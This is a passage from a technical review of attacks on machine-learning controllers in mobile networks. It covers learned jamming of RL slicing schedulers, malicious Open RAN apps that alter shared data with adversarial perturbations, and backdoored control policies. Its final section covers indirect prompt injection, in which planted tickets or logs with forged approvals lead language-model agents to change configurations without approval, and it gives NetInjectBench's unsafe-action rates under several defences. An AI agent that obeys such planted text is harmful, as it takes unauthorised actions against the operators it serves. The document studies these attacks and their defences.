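| 1 | 1.447 | 1.343 | 1.000 | 1,038 | 1,035 | 1,197 |
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.587 | 1.489 | 1,191 | 1,060 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 1.957 | 1.684 | 1.813 | 1,548 | 1,028 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 2.014 | 1.775 | 2.061 | 2,086 | 1,207 | 1,180 |
| 5 | 2.714 | 1.772 | 2.273 | 2,038 | 1,365 | 1,202 |

When it jammed five blocks, the learned attack cut the reward by 90%, a 19% larger fall than random jamming of five blocks caused. The paper reports that the learned attack caused up to a 53% larger fall and up to 77% longer recovery than rival attacks, but these figures are the widest gaps across all the rivals and numbers of blocks tested. At four blocks, random jamming caused a slightly larger fall than the learned attack. The random jamming results are averages over 20 runs, and the paper mentions no such averaging for the other two attacks, so small differences mean little.

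The myopic jammer's results support the case for learning. Its choices were predictable, and the controller learned to work around them, so the controller's reward kept rising during the attack.

### How much of the loss outlasts the jamming

Shi and colleagues present the lasting effect as the main advantage of their attack over ordinary jamming, but their measure of recovery makes it look much larger than it probably was. They track the average reward over the past 1,000 slots, and when the jamming stops, all of those slots come from the attack. Even if the controller returned to normal at once, the average would take about 1,000 slots to recover fully.

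In that case the average would climb in a straight line from its lowest point, a distance $G$ below normal. The shortfall added up over the recovery would be

$$\tfrac12\times 1000\times G=500\,G.$$

For five blocks, $G=2.714$ gives 1,357, and the paper reports a total of 1,410. The difference of 53 is an estimate of the reward lost after the jamming stopped. It equals the normal reward of 17 or 18 slots, or about four milliseconds of service. The attack reduced the reward by about 2,714 over its last 1,000 slots.

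This estimate assumes that the jamming did equal damage throughout those 1,000 slots. The results are similar in the other cases. The calculation leaves at most 4% of the reported total unexplained for the learned attack, and less than 2% for the other two. The longest recoveries took just over 2,000 slots, which is less than half a second, and the average was probably within about 2% of normal for the second half of each.

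### Defences and their costs

Q-Protect, the first defence in the paper, stops updating the table when the average reward drops by 10%. This keeps misleading updates out of the table but cannot protect the transmissions being jammed. It would also stop the controller from adapting to a harmless change that lowered the reward.

Two other defences make the controller harder to predict. RandomOpt chooses at random among the actions tied for best, which does not reduce performance if the table is accurate. RandomTop chooses at random among all actions worth at least half as much as the best one, so it loses some performance even when nobody is attacking, though the paper does not report how much. Neither defence helps against random jamming.

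The fourth defence, MisNACK, uses extra transmissions to mislead the jammer about its success. A device sends its failure message on a block that the jammer has not attacked, or sends several messages if all its blocks are under attack.

Every defence shortened recovery when three or more blocks were jammed, but RandomOpt and RandomTop lengthened it when only two were. Shi and colleagues recommend combining Q-Protect, RandomTop and MisNACK, and they also tested this combination on a base station with only five blocks. It reduced the largest fall in reward from 0.799 to 0.679 when the jammer hit two blocks, but increased it from 0.476 to 0.536 when the jammer hit one.

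### Several base stations and a jammer that listens

Two years later, *Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023) simulated a more demanding case, in which five base stations share 16 channels among 30 moving users. Each station has its own neural network for assigning channels. During training, one shared network evaluates the decisions of all five, because stations that use the same channel interfere with each other. The reward for a request equals its amount of data if it finishes in time, and the negative of that amount if it fails.

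This jammer needs no failure messages and knows only where the base stations are. It listens to the power in every channel for one slot, then jams up to eight channels in the next, with as much power per channel as a base station. It learns to pick channels that are likely to be busy, which it estimates for channel $c$ as

$$\hat N_c=\frac{\beta N_c^{\text{before}}+N_c^{\text{after}}}{\beta+1},$$

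where the two $N_c$ are the power it heard just before and just after jamming. The weight $\beta$ grows when jamming tends to make the stations reassign their channels, since what the jammer hears afterwards is then a poor guide.

| Jammer | Average reward | Requests completed, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.47 | 93.33 |
| Loudest channels in the last listening slot, no learning | 14.82 | 82.36 |
| Random choice favouring the best channels, with perfect channel knowledge | 11.03 | 76.07 |
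| Learned | 9.16 | 73.89 |

The learned jammer cut the reward by 53% but the number of completed requests by only about a fifth. The reward fell more because each failure counts as a loss. Wang and colleagues took these measurements after the controllers had adapted, with the jammer still running, so the figures describe the immediate loss and do not measure recovery.

Their defence trains five different policies and switches between them at random, with probabilities calculated so that the jammer gains as little as possible from predicting them. To keep the policies different, training rewards policy $e$ with

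$$R_e=u-\zeta\sum_{e'\neq e}\sigma_{e'}\,\rho(e,e').$$

Here $u$ is the ordinary reward, $\sigma_{e'}$ the probability of using policy $e'$, $\rho$ the number of choices that two policies have in common and $\zeta$ the weight of the penalty. The share of requests completed rose from 73.68% to 84.90% against a jammer with one policy, and from 72.57% to 78.76% against a jammer that also mixed policies. Performance without jamming did not suffer, so the drawback is having to train and store five policies.

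### Suspending learning, and decoys

A test of Q-Protect's basic idea helps separate the two kinds of loss. *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Salehi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors from the equipment maker Ericsson, simulated a controller that passes what it has learned to a second one. A jammer that sensed which blocks were in use and learned to target them halved throughput and raised delays by 60%. Suspending learning worked well against a constant jammer but did little against this one, so most of the smart jammer's damage must have been direct, at least while it was transmitting.

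Salehi and colleagues had more success with decoys. An extra antenna transmits on unused blocks, and the jammer wastes its energy on them. The researchers report 80% more throughput and 70% less delay than under attack. A 70% cut from that level would leave delay at less than half of what it was before the attack, so the figure may mean that the defence removed 70% of the added delay. The decoys consume power, and the defender has to know which blocks the jammer is hitting.

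### Broken guarantees and recovery in 2026

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, April 2026) measures the harm in terms of broken service guarantees (SLAs). Its simulated base station has 11 blocks and three slices. When active, eMBB needs five blocks, URLLC three and mMTC one. A slice meets its SLA if its average data rate is high enough and the base station has served enough of its requests over the past 20 slots: at least 85% for eMBB, 95% for URLLC or 80% for mMTC.

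The controller, a neural network that takes the place of the table, chooses which slices to serve. Its reward is

$$r_t=\sum_k w_k s_k-2\sum_k(1-\mathrm{SLA}_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the slice's weight, $s_k$ is 1 if the base station serves it successfully, and $\mathrm{SLA}_k$ is 1 if it meets its agreement. The weights add up to only 1.3, so a single slice in violation costs more than perfect service to all three can earn.

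The jammer can hit up to five blocks, enough for either eMBB alone or URLLC and mMTC together. It received more reward for hitting two slices, so URLLC and mMTC suffered frequent violations while eMBB was hardly affected. URLLC is especially vulnerable because it makes only about eight requests in 20 slots, so a single failure puts its success rate below 95% until that failure drops out of the window.

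After the jamming stopped, the eMBB slice recovered before the other two. The reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never faced an attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui show the recovery in graphs but do not state how long it took. They did not compare their jammer with a random or myopic one, and they did not test any defence.

The simulated network also doesn't need a learned controller. The three slices together need only nine of the 11 blocks, so a fixed rule that serves every active slice would always work when there is no attack. Under attack, this rule would lose the same transmissions as the learned controller, because the learned controller cannot move a slice to other blocks either. Once the attack ended, the fixed rule would meet every guarantee again within 20 slots. If the learned controller took longer to recover, learning would have caused the extra harm,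 but an operator with this much spare capacity would have no reason to use a learned controller.

### Would a fixed rule do better?

None of these four studies compares its learned controller with a non-learning scheduler under the same jamming. Wang and colleagues test three fixed rules, but only without a jammer. The closest comparison is in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021), where the attacker sends fake requests for capacity instead of jamming. The table gives the total weight of genuine requests served in 1,000 slots.

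| Scheduler | No attack | Under attack | Loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,786 | 523 | 71 |
| Myopic | 1,422 | 653 | 54 |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70 |
| Random | 1,318 | 483 | 63 |

The attack badly damaged every scheduler, including those that do not learn. The learned scheduler lost the most, though only slightly more than first come, first served. It still served more than two of the three fixed rules did, but the myopic rule overtook it. Shi and Sagduyu explain that the learned scheduler reserved capacity for valuable requests it expected, and the fake requests all carried the highest weight. This weakness of learning accounts for only a small part of the total loss.

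A slow recovery from jamming does not prove that learning went wrong. Delavari and Farooq (2026), in *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing*, point out that a queue built up during jamming can delay traffic long afterwards. In their simulation, eight URLLC devices receive 41.6 megabits per second in total, and the jammer is on for 1.25 seconds at a time. If the slice could carry 45 megabits per second normally and 35 under jamming, each burst would leave 8.25 megabits waiting. With 3.4 megabits per second to spare after the burst, the queue would take about 2.4 seconds to clear, even under a fixed scheduler.

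Delavari and Farooq compared a learned controller with fixed rules under identical jamming. The learned controller decides when to release a reserve of 18 blocks. It kept URLLC delays low and used the reserve more efficiently than a rule that tried to replace every jammed block. That rule did worse under heavy jamming because the reserve ran out. But the jammer followed a schedule and did not respond to the controller, which had been trained against the same kind of jamming. Sagduyu and Erpek, who co-wrote the 2021 attack paper, have since used reinforcement learning for defence. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (with colleagues, 2025), a transmitter learns to change its power, modulation and channel to avoid a jammer that reacts to it.

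For jamming to corrupt a controller's learning, the controller must also learn while in service. The one that Shi and colleagues attacked starts from a random table and learns everything on the live network. The specifications for O-RAN, an industry effort to let operators combine radio equipment and control software from different suppliers, do not allow this. According to *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* (2022), they require developers to train and test a model offline first, but permit fine-tuning on live data afterwards. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (2023) cites the same rule as its reason for limiting how often a controller tries random actions in service. Unlike a controller with fixed parameters, one that is fine-tuned in service could learn bad habits from a jammer, but it could also learn to avoid the jammer,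 as the 2021 controller did with the myopic attack.

All the slicing attacks described here ran in simulation. The jammer in the 2021 study always knows which blocks are free, and its signal always ruins the transmission it hits. Shi and Sagduyu relaxed the first assumption for their flooding attack and found that sensing errors of up to 20% changed the genuine reward by at most 7%. A jammer on a real network would also have to sense the blocks, choose among them and start transmitting within a fraction of a 0.23-millisecond slot.

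## Malicious apps in Open RAN controllers

The jammers in the slicing studies influenced a controller from outside by making transmissions fail. In Open RAN, an attack can also come from within, because operators can run other companies' apps inside a mobile network's controllers. A malicious app may be able to write directly into the data that another app's model reads. The main objection to feature-space attacks on intrusion detectors, that attackers rarely have this kind of access, may therefore not apply in an Open RAN controller.

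### Two controllers and a shared database

In older mobile networks, the radio on the mast and the unit that processes its signals communicate in a way specific to one manufacturer, so an operator has to buy both from the same company. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence among the problems that led to Open RAN, which dates from 2018. Open RAN divides a base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, connected by published interfaces so that parts from different suppliers can work together.

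Two controllers adjust these units. The near-real-time controller, or fast controller, hosts apps called xApps, which measure, decide and act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. For example, they manage interference or hand phones over from one cell to the next. The non-real-time controller, or slow controller, hosts rApps, which save power and set long-term policies. Their control loops take more than 1 second, and often minutes or hours.

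*StormShield* (2026) explains that an xApp subscribes to measurements from the central and distributed units over a link called E2 and can send commands back. rApps receive coarser measurements and pass policies down to the fast controller.

The xApps also share a database of performance measurements, such as throughput and signal quality. They can read, add and change records through a software interface called the shared data layer. This saves work because one app can process raw data for all the others, but an app that changes a record also changes what every other app reads.

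### What an app may do

An operator checks an app before installing it. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure set out in the O-RAN specifications. The supplier submits the app with its credentials, the operator issues a certificate, and the controller verifies that nobody has altered the package. The app then receives a role that determines which data it can read or write.

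These checks leave gaps. A valid signature identifies who released an app but doesn't show that the app is harmless, and malicious code can stay inactive until after installation. Gajjar and colleagues report that most controllers do not monitor how apps behave while running. An operator may also grant write access when read access would be enough, and some apps need write access for legitimate work, such as combining measurements for other apps. Gajjar and colleagues cite data leaks at Virgin Media O2, NTT Com and SK Telecom as evidence that such mistakes happen. Those cases make careless configuration plausible, but none involved an Open RAN app.

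Chiu (2026), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications*, proposes stricter checks in which the operator would also require a list of the app's software components and proof of where and how the supplier built it. The operator would reject any app that asks for more privileges than its approved profile allows. Chiu works through three scenarios on paper and leaves measurements for future work.

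The harmful behaviour may also be in an app's model rather than its code. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes a growing market in ready-trained control policies, which operators buy because training their own costs too much. A seller could hide a backdoor in one. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such backdoors by searching for sequences of actions that make a policy fail. In simulated Open RAN networks, this method raised the detection rate for well-hidden triggers by more than 61 percentage points.

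### An attack with full knowledge of the model

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, attacked an xApp that detects jamming on a small working network they built with a base station, one user device, a jammer and a fast controller. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* had reported a similar attack in simulation the year before.

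The victim xApp has two versions. One classifies 10-millisecond spectrograms of the signal. The other uses four performance measurements (signal quality, throughput, error rate and the current transmission scheme) over 15 time windows. If the xApp detects no interference, the base station uses the fastest transmission scheme. If it detects a jammer, the base station adapts the scheme to the conditions, which is slower but avoids errors.

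The attack assumes full knowledge of the victim's model. The malicious xApp reads the latest record from the database, computes a perturbation with the fast gradient sign method or five steps of projected gradient descent, and writes the altered record back. This is meant to hide the jammer so that the base station keeps sending at a rate the jammed channel cannot carry.

With a perturbation of size $\varepsilon=0.1$, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for performance measurements. These figures do not fit the stated aim of always pushing the answer towards "no interference". Such an attack would leave clean records correctly labelled, so accuracy over both classes could not fall far below the share of clean records. The figures must therefore cover only jammed records, or come from an attack that pushed each record towards its wrong label.

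In the live test, the jammer transmitted for the second half of a three-minute session. Throughput fell and errors rose under both methods. The one-step method did slightly more damage, probably because it altered more of the records before the victim read them. A full loop, from collecting the signal to sending a command, took 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 with performance measurements.

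Chiejina and colleagues acknowledge that a person could see the changes in a spectrogram even at a size of 0.03.

### Copying the victim

Gajjar and colleagues, who include one of the 2024 authors, attacked the same kind of xApp without access to its model. Their malicious app needs to read the victim's inputs and decisions and to write to the shared database. The attack has three steps:

1. The app records inputs together with the victim's decisions, which is hard-label feedback. It trains several types of neural network on these pairs and keeps the one that agrees with the victim most often as its surrogate model.
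2. Using the surrogate, it computes a universal perturbation by the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.
3. It adds this fixed pattern to new records in the database before the victim reads them.

This app only watches decisions the victim already makes, whereas an attacker who probes a network from outside, as with NetMasquerade, has to send traffic that the detector may block. But the test made copying easy, because the attacker observed the victim's decisions on 3,000 spectrograms. That is the size of the entire dataset, so the surrogate probably learned from the same examples as the victim. A real malicious app could use only the data that passed through the network after it was installed.

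The table shows the victim's accuracy under attack. "Agreement" is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the victim gave the same answer. The first surrogate has the same architecture as the victim, which an attacker would not normally know.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Input-specific, size 0.1 | Input-specific, size 0.2 | Universal, size 0.1 | Universal, size 0.3 | Universal, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
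| Victim's architecture | 0.989 | 0.220 | 0.058 | 0.902 | 0.603 | 0.358 |
| DenseNet | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.662 | 0.988 | 0.745 | 0.373 |
| MobileNet | 0.828 | 0.899 | 0.636 | 0.969 | 0.847 | 0.598 |
| ResNet | 0.988 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.764 |
| Single layer | 0.623 | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.992 | 0.898 | 0.720 |

DenseNet produced the most effective universal perturbation of any surrogate model an attacker could realistically have. A perturbation of size 0.1 had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 0.988, but one of size 0.5 cut accuracy to 0.373, which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes.

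A perturbation size of 0.5 is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it lets each pixel change by half the full range. Gajjar and colleagues also report an average perturbation distance of 0.159 for this case. They define it as the Euclidean length of the change, but the values only make sense as an average change per pixel, which would be about 16% of the range. They did not test random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage those would have caused.

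A surrogate's agreement with the victim was a poor guide to its usefulness. ResNet gave the same answer as the victim 98.8% of the time, but its universal perturbation of size 0.5 was the weakest. Even the single-layer network, which agreed only 62.3% of the time, produced a stronger one. An attacker following the paper's selection rule would have picked DenseNet and done well, but could have picked ResNet from a slightly different set of candidates.

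Some statements in the paper's text do not match its own results:

- The text puts the DenseNet attack "0.015%" behind the one with the victim's architecture. The accuracies are 0.373 and 0.358, so the gap is 1.5 percentage points.
- For the surrogate with the victim's architecture, input-specific perturbations supposedly lower accuracy by 0.28 more than universal ones of the same size. The average gap over the five sizes tested is 0.53. An average over all five surrogates would give 0.29.
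- At a similar average change per pixel, universal perturbations supposedly do better for every cloned architecture. This comparison sets a universal size of 0.5 against an input-specific size of 0.2. ResNet is an exception, with accuracies of 0.764 and 0.503, and so is the victim's own architecture, with 0.358 and 0.058.

### Speed

Input-specific perturbations are usually stronger at a given size, but the app has to compute a new one for every record. Even with the one-step method, this took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet, while the fast controller must complete its whole loop within 1 second. Gajjar and colleagues calculate that the attack would miss 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. These rates correspond to a new spectrogram every half second. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, and adding it to a record takes almost no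 time.

The delay comes from the size of the surrogates, so it doesn't apply to all input-specific attacks. Chiejina and colleagues computed perturbations on the victim's much smaller model while their testbed was running, and those attacks lowered throughput. A faster computer or a compact surrogate might bring input-specific attacks within the time limit.

In the live test, Gajjar and colleagues used MobileNet for both kinds of attack. With the universal perturbation, the xApp failed to recognise the jamming and the base station kept a fixed transmission scheme, so throughput fell and more blocks of data arrived with errors. The input-specific attack did less harm because the xApp received many unaltered spectrograms and classified them correctly. Gajjar and colleagues present these results as curves and report neither the average losses nor the size of the perturbation. They rejected DenseNet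 because it was too slow, but speed matters only for input-specific attacks. DenseNet's universal perturbation would also have been ready in advance, and might have done more damage.

The malicious app does little damage here on its own. Someone also has to operate a jammer near the base station, and the attack stops the network from adapting to the jamming.

### Switching off cells

The second victim is an rApp that saves power. Each site in this scenario has a coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and two capacity cells, which add speed where many people gather. The rApp checks how much of each cell's radio capacity is in use and chooses one of six actions: switching on or off the first capacity cell, the second, or both. Gajjar and colleagues trained it on 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes.

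With six possible outputs, the attacker can choose the most harmful one, such as switching off both capacity cells at a busy time. The universal perturbation $u$ therefore has to push inputs towards a target label $t$. The algorithm is the one used against the xApp, except that each addition to $u$ must produce this label and not just any wrong one:

$$\Delta u_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x_i+u+r)=t,$$

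where $x_i$ is a sample and $C$ is the surrogate's decision. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced the chosen action and, in the columns headed "any error", the percentage that produced any wrong action.

| Surrogate | Size 0.1, chosen | Size 0.1, any error | Size 0.3, chosen | Size 0.3, any error | Size 0.5, chosen | Size 0.5, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's architecture | 18.7 | 33.1 | 52.4 | 79.2 | 78.6 | 95.3 |
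| MobileNet | 14.6 | 25.2 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 68.8 | 90.0 |
| ResNet | 1.4 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet | 1.7 | 16.6 | 44.6 | 69.7 | 32.4 | 63.8 |
| Single layer | 14.5 | 25.1 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 32.7 | 68.5 |

MobileNet was the best realistic surrogate at a perturbation size of 0.5, with 68.8% targeted and 90.0% untargeted success. A larger perturbation did not always work better. With DenseNet, targeted success fell from 44.6% to 32.4% when the size rose from 0.3 to 0.5, and an attacker could not have known this without trying both sizes on the victim. If the load figures run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 could make a cell at 80% of capacity appear to be at 30%.

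Speed matters less in the slow controller, where new data arrives every 15 minutes. Projected gradient descent took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each, so one computer could handle about 250 sites in each 15-minute interval. Gajjar and colleagues prefer universal perturbations because a large network may have thousands of cells.

To measure the effect on users, they ran the rApp with an emulator from the test-equipment company Keysight, which imitated three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two of the six capacity cells at peak time. Users of those two cells moved to the coverage cell, overloading it, and total download throughput dropped sharply. The paper shows the drop in a graph but gives no percentage.

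### Two defences with opposite results

Chiejina and colleagues defended their xApp by distillation. One network, the teacher, learns the task, and a student network of the same design learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as the true labels. A network converts its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities by

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. For scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while a temperature of 4 gives 73% and 27%. Training on these softer values is supposed to make the student less sensitive to small changes in the input.

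Against attacks of size 0.1, distillation restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for performance measurements. Adversarial training did much worse, but it used only examples of size 0.02, a fifth the size of the largest attack tested.

Gajjar and colleagues found the reverse. They counted an attack as successful once the victim's accuracy fell below 50%. To succeed, the attacker had to raise the average change per pixel by only 0.05 against distillation, but by 0.16, to a total of 0.35, against adversarial training. Their adversarial training used seven perturbation sizes from 0.02 to 0.5, which probably explains most of the improvement over the earlier result. Distillation may have failed because the attacker computed the perturbations on a surrogate model trained without it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already defeated distillation on images in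 2016, with a stronger attack that Chiejina and colleagues left for future work.

An average change of 0.35 is over a third of the pixel range, so adversarial training made the attack very conspicuous. But the defender had the advantage of training on examples from the same DenseNet surrogate that the attacker used. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training also reduced the overall success of targeted attacks more than distillation did, although distillation worked better against small perturbations.

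### The energy cost of a defence

Gajjar and colleagues chose these defences because both add work during training but none when the model makes a decision. Other defences need many models. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity used by one of these, deep partition aggregation, in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. This defence against poisoning divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a poisoned example can influence only one vote.

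Splitting the data into more parts gives better protection but leaves each model with less to learn from. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the attack caused fewer than 1% of its intended errors when up to 15% of the data were poisoned. That share rose to 28% when 40% were poisoned. With 500 parts, accuracy was only about 50%.

Training with 500 parts used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of more than 10%. The amount of poisoned data made no clear difference. These figures compare two settings of the same defence, one of them too inaccurate to use, so they do not show how much energy the defence adds compared with an unprotected model. Losada and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, not network data. They did not measure the energy used to run 15 models for each decision, which may matter more than training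 energy for a controller that decides every second.

### Whether the attacker needs adversarial examples

An app that can overwrite another app's data could do the same harm more simply by falsifying the data. It could hide a jammer by replacing each jammed spectrogram with one recorded before the jamming began. The victim would correctly find no interference in the old recording, whatever model it used, so the attacker would need neither a surrogate model nor a perturbation. The app could also get capacity cells switched off by reporting that they were almost empty. Neither Chiejina and colleagues nor Gajjar and colleagues compared their attacks with this kind of falsification.

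An app may be able to cause harm without touching the data. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) points out that a compromised app could manipulate the control logic. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) describes a flaw in one fast controller that let a malformed message from an xApp crash the component handling the E2 link, which cut off control of the base stations. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) lists another attack, which uses the fast controller to send users' traffic to a dead end.

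The usual reply is that small changes are harder to notice. A crashed controller or missing traffic prompts an investigation at once, whereas slightly altered measurements could degrade service for weeks and look like poor radio conditions. Small changes might also pass a check that rejects impossible values or exact copies of old records.

This is a good reason to prefer small perturbations, but the attacks that worked without knowledge of the model were not small. A universal perturbation also adds the same pattern to every record, so a defender could average many spectrograms and look for it. An old but genuine spectrogram might be harder to recognise as false than one whose pixels were changed by an average of 16% of their range. The case for adversarial examples is stronger when the attacker knows the model. Chiejina and colleagues needed much smaller changes in that setting, though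 even these were visible.

In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) built a monitor to detect attacks on the fast controller. One part inspects incoming messages, another looks for measurements that do not fit the recent past, and a third requests a fingerprint of each xApp's running code and compares it with a registered one. Together they added less than 80 milliseconds for a network with 500 devices. A delay of 80 milliseconds fits within a half-second loop, but it is longer than the entire 56-millisecond loop that Chiejina and colleagues measured for performance data.

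The monitor could miss the malicious apps described here. An app that was harmful from the start would have a matching fingerprint, because the operator registered the harmful version. The measurement detector subscribes to reports from the base station, so it might receive the original reports while another app alters the copies in the database. To detect this, it would have to check the copies as well.

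Restricting write access would be more effective than any of these defences. If only the app that produced a record could change it, neither adversarial examples nor plain falsification would work unless the attacker controlled that app. Operators can already set such limits through app roles, but must set them correctly.

### An attacker who can only read

Read access alone can also help an attacker. The fast controller can share network statistics with authorised outside systems, such as a traffic-management service, through an interface called Y1. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when one of these recipients passes the statistics on to a jammer. The jammer uses the network's own measurements to choose when to transmit, without fooling a model or altering any data.

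In the first test, a base station sent data to one device at 4 megabits per second about 75% of the time and was idle otherwise. The guided jammer received an update every second and transmitted whenever the data rate was above a threshold.

| Jammer | Time active, % | Blocks with errors, % | Fall in data rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Always on | 100 | 64.27 | 45.4 |
| Random | 56 | 34.54 | 23.4 |
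| Guided by Y1 | 73 | 61.52 | 40.5 |

The guided jammer did almost as much damage as the one that transmitted continuously, with 27% less transmission time. This saves energy and leaves less signal for anyone trying to locate the jammer to trace.

In the second test, the traffic alternated between fast, medium, slow and idle periods, and the jammer could be active for only 10% to 25% of the session. The jammer grouped earlier measurements into types of traffic and then attacked only the fastest. When active for 25% of the session, it cut the data rate by 18.1%, compared with 11.9% for random jamming, because the fastest periods made up a quarter of the session but carried about half of the data. At 10%, the two jammers cut the rate by nearly the same amount, 11.5% and 11.1%.

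The random jammer's effect fell from 11.1% to 8.4% when its active time rose from 10% to 20%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Ganiyu and colleagues had to build their own Y1 connection because the open-source controllers did not yet have one. Some of the statistics the team shared are not explicitly in the Y1 specification.

They did not compare their jammer with one that listens for transmissions, like the jammers in the slicing studies. Such a jammer would need no access to the controller and could react faster than once a second. Y1 would give an attacker a clearer advantage where listening is difficult, or where the statistics reveal something that the radio signal does not, such as which service the traffic belongs to.

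## Prompt injection against language-model agents that operate networks

The malicious Open RAN apps needed write access to a shared database, but an attacker may only need to get a sentence into a support ticket or an error log to mislead a language-model agent, because the agent reads such text to diagnose network problems. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the agent reads during its normal work, and the agent acts on the instructions or false claims in it.

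### From a ticket to a command

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent handles a fault. A ticket or an automatic alert reports that a service has become slow. The agent looks up recent changes, requests logs and measurements that could distinguish the possible causes, and proposes a repair, such as undoing the latest change. Each request is a tool call, in which the model names a program and supplies its arguments. Depending on its permissions, the agent either passes the repair to an engineer or applies it.

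*FaulT-Bench* (2026) lists diagnosis systems in use at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba, and notes that developers tested such systems on real faults that had been reported accurately. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes MX-AI, a group of agents that answers an Open RAN operator's requests using live measurements, logs and the network's layout. Most of these agents still have limited powers. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined, eight could only read data and five could propose or make restricted changes.

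Outsiders write some of the text these agents read, such as customer tickets and the parts of failed requests that servers often log. The model receives this text together with its operator's instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Bilal and colleagues call this a confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker can get an authorised agent to misuse a tool instead of having to break into it.

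The planted text works through its meaning, whereas the numerical perturbations in earlier sections shift an input across a decision boundary. Researchers judge those perturbations by their size, but planted text can be long and conspicuous, so a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of a change offers no protection against it. The text may contain a false instruction, such as an order to apply a change at once, or false evidence, such as a forged approval. This makes it more like the plain falsification of Open RAN data than like an adversarial perturbation.

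For mobile networks, the danger has still mostly been argued rather than demonstrated. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes a hypothetical log entry that tells an agent to give an unverified device maximum bandwidth, but does not test the attack. In *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, Bui, Trinh and Kim (2025) warn of instructions hidden in sensor data and control messages, but their experiment uses a numerical perturbation.

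### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose a tool call after reading text. In each of 130 scenarios, a model receives an operator's task and one document, such as a ticket, alert, log excerpt or chat message, and chooses one of six simulated tools. Three of the tools fetch measurements, logs or written procedures, and the other three show the network's layout, open a ticket or change a configuration.

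Forty scenarios contain no attack, and another 40 contain weak attacks that openly tell the model to ignore policy. The 40 strong attacks use more plausible falsehoods, such as a forged approval or an urgent notice from a supplier. In the last ten scenarios, the operator really has approved a configuration change. Three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were tested on all 80 attacks, for a total of 240 trials. An action counted as unsafe if it changed a configuration without approval or, in some scenarios, revealed the network's layout.

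The first three defences change only the prompt. One warns the model not to trust the document, Self-Reminder repeats the warning after the document, and Spotlighting marks where the document begins and ends. The fourth has the same model judge the proposed call in a second pass, without seeing the document. The last two are ordinary program rules. One blocks all configuration changes, and the other is a gate that checks approval records. The first three result columns give the percentage of trials that ended in an unsafe action.

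| Defence | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | All attacks | Useful actions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.50 | 97.50 | 82.50 | 16.67 |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.45 | 37.82 | 25.63 | 72.69 |
| Self-Reminder | 10.83 | 32.50 | 21.67 | 75.00 |
| Spotlighting | 8.33 | 28.33 | 18.33 | 77.50 |
| Second-pass judge | 5.00 | 15.00 | 10.00 | 84.58 |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 94.17 |
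| Approval gate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.17 |

The models differed widely around these averages. With a warning in the prompt, Llama took an unsafe action in 3.75% of trials and Qwen in 63.75%. An operator who tested a prompt on one model would learn little about how well the same prompt protects another.

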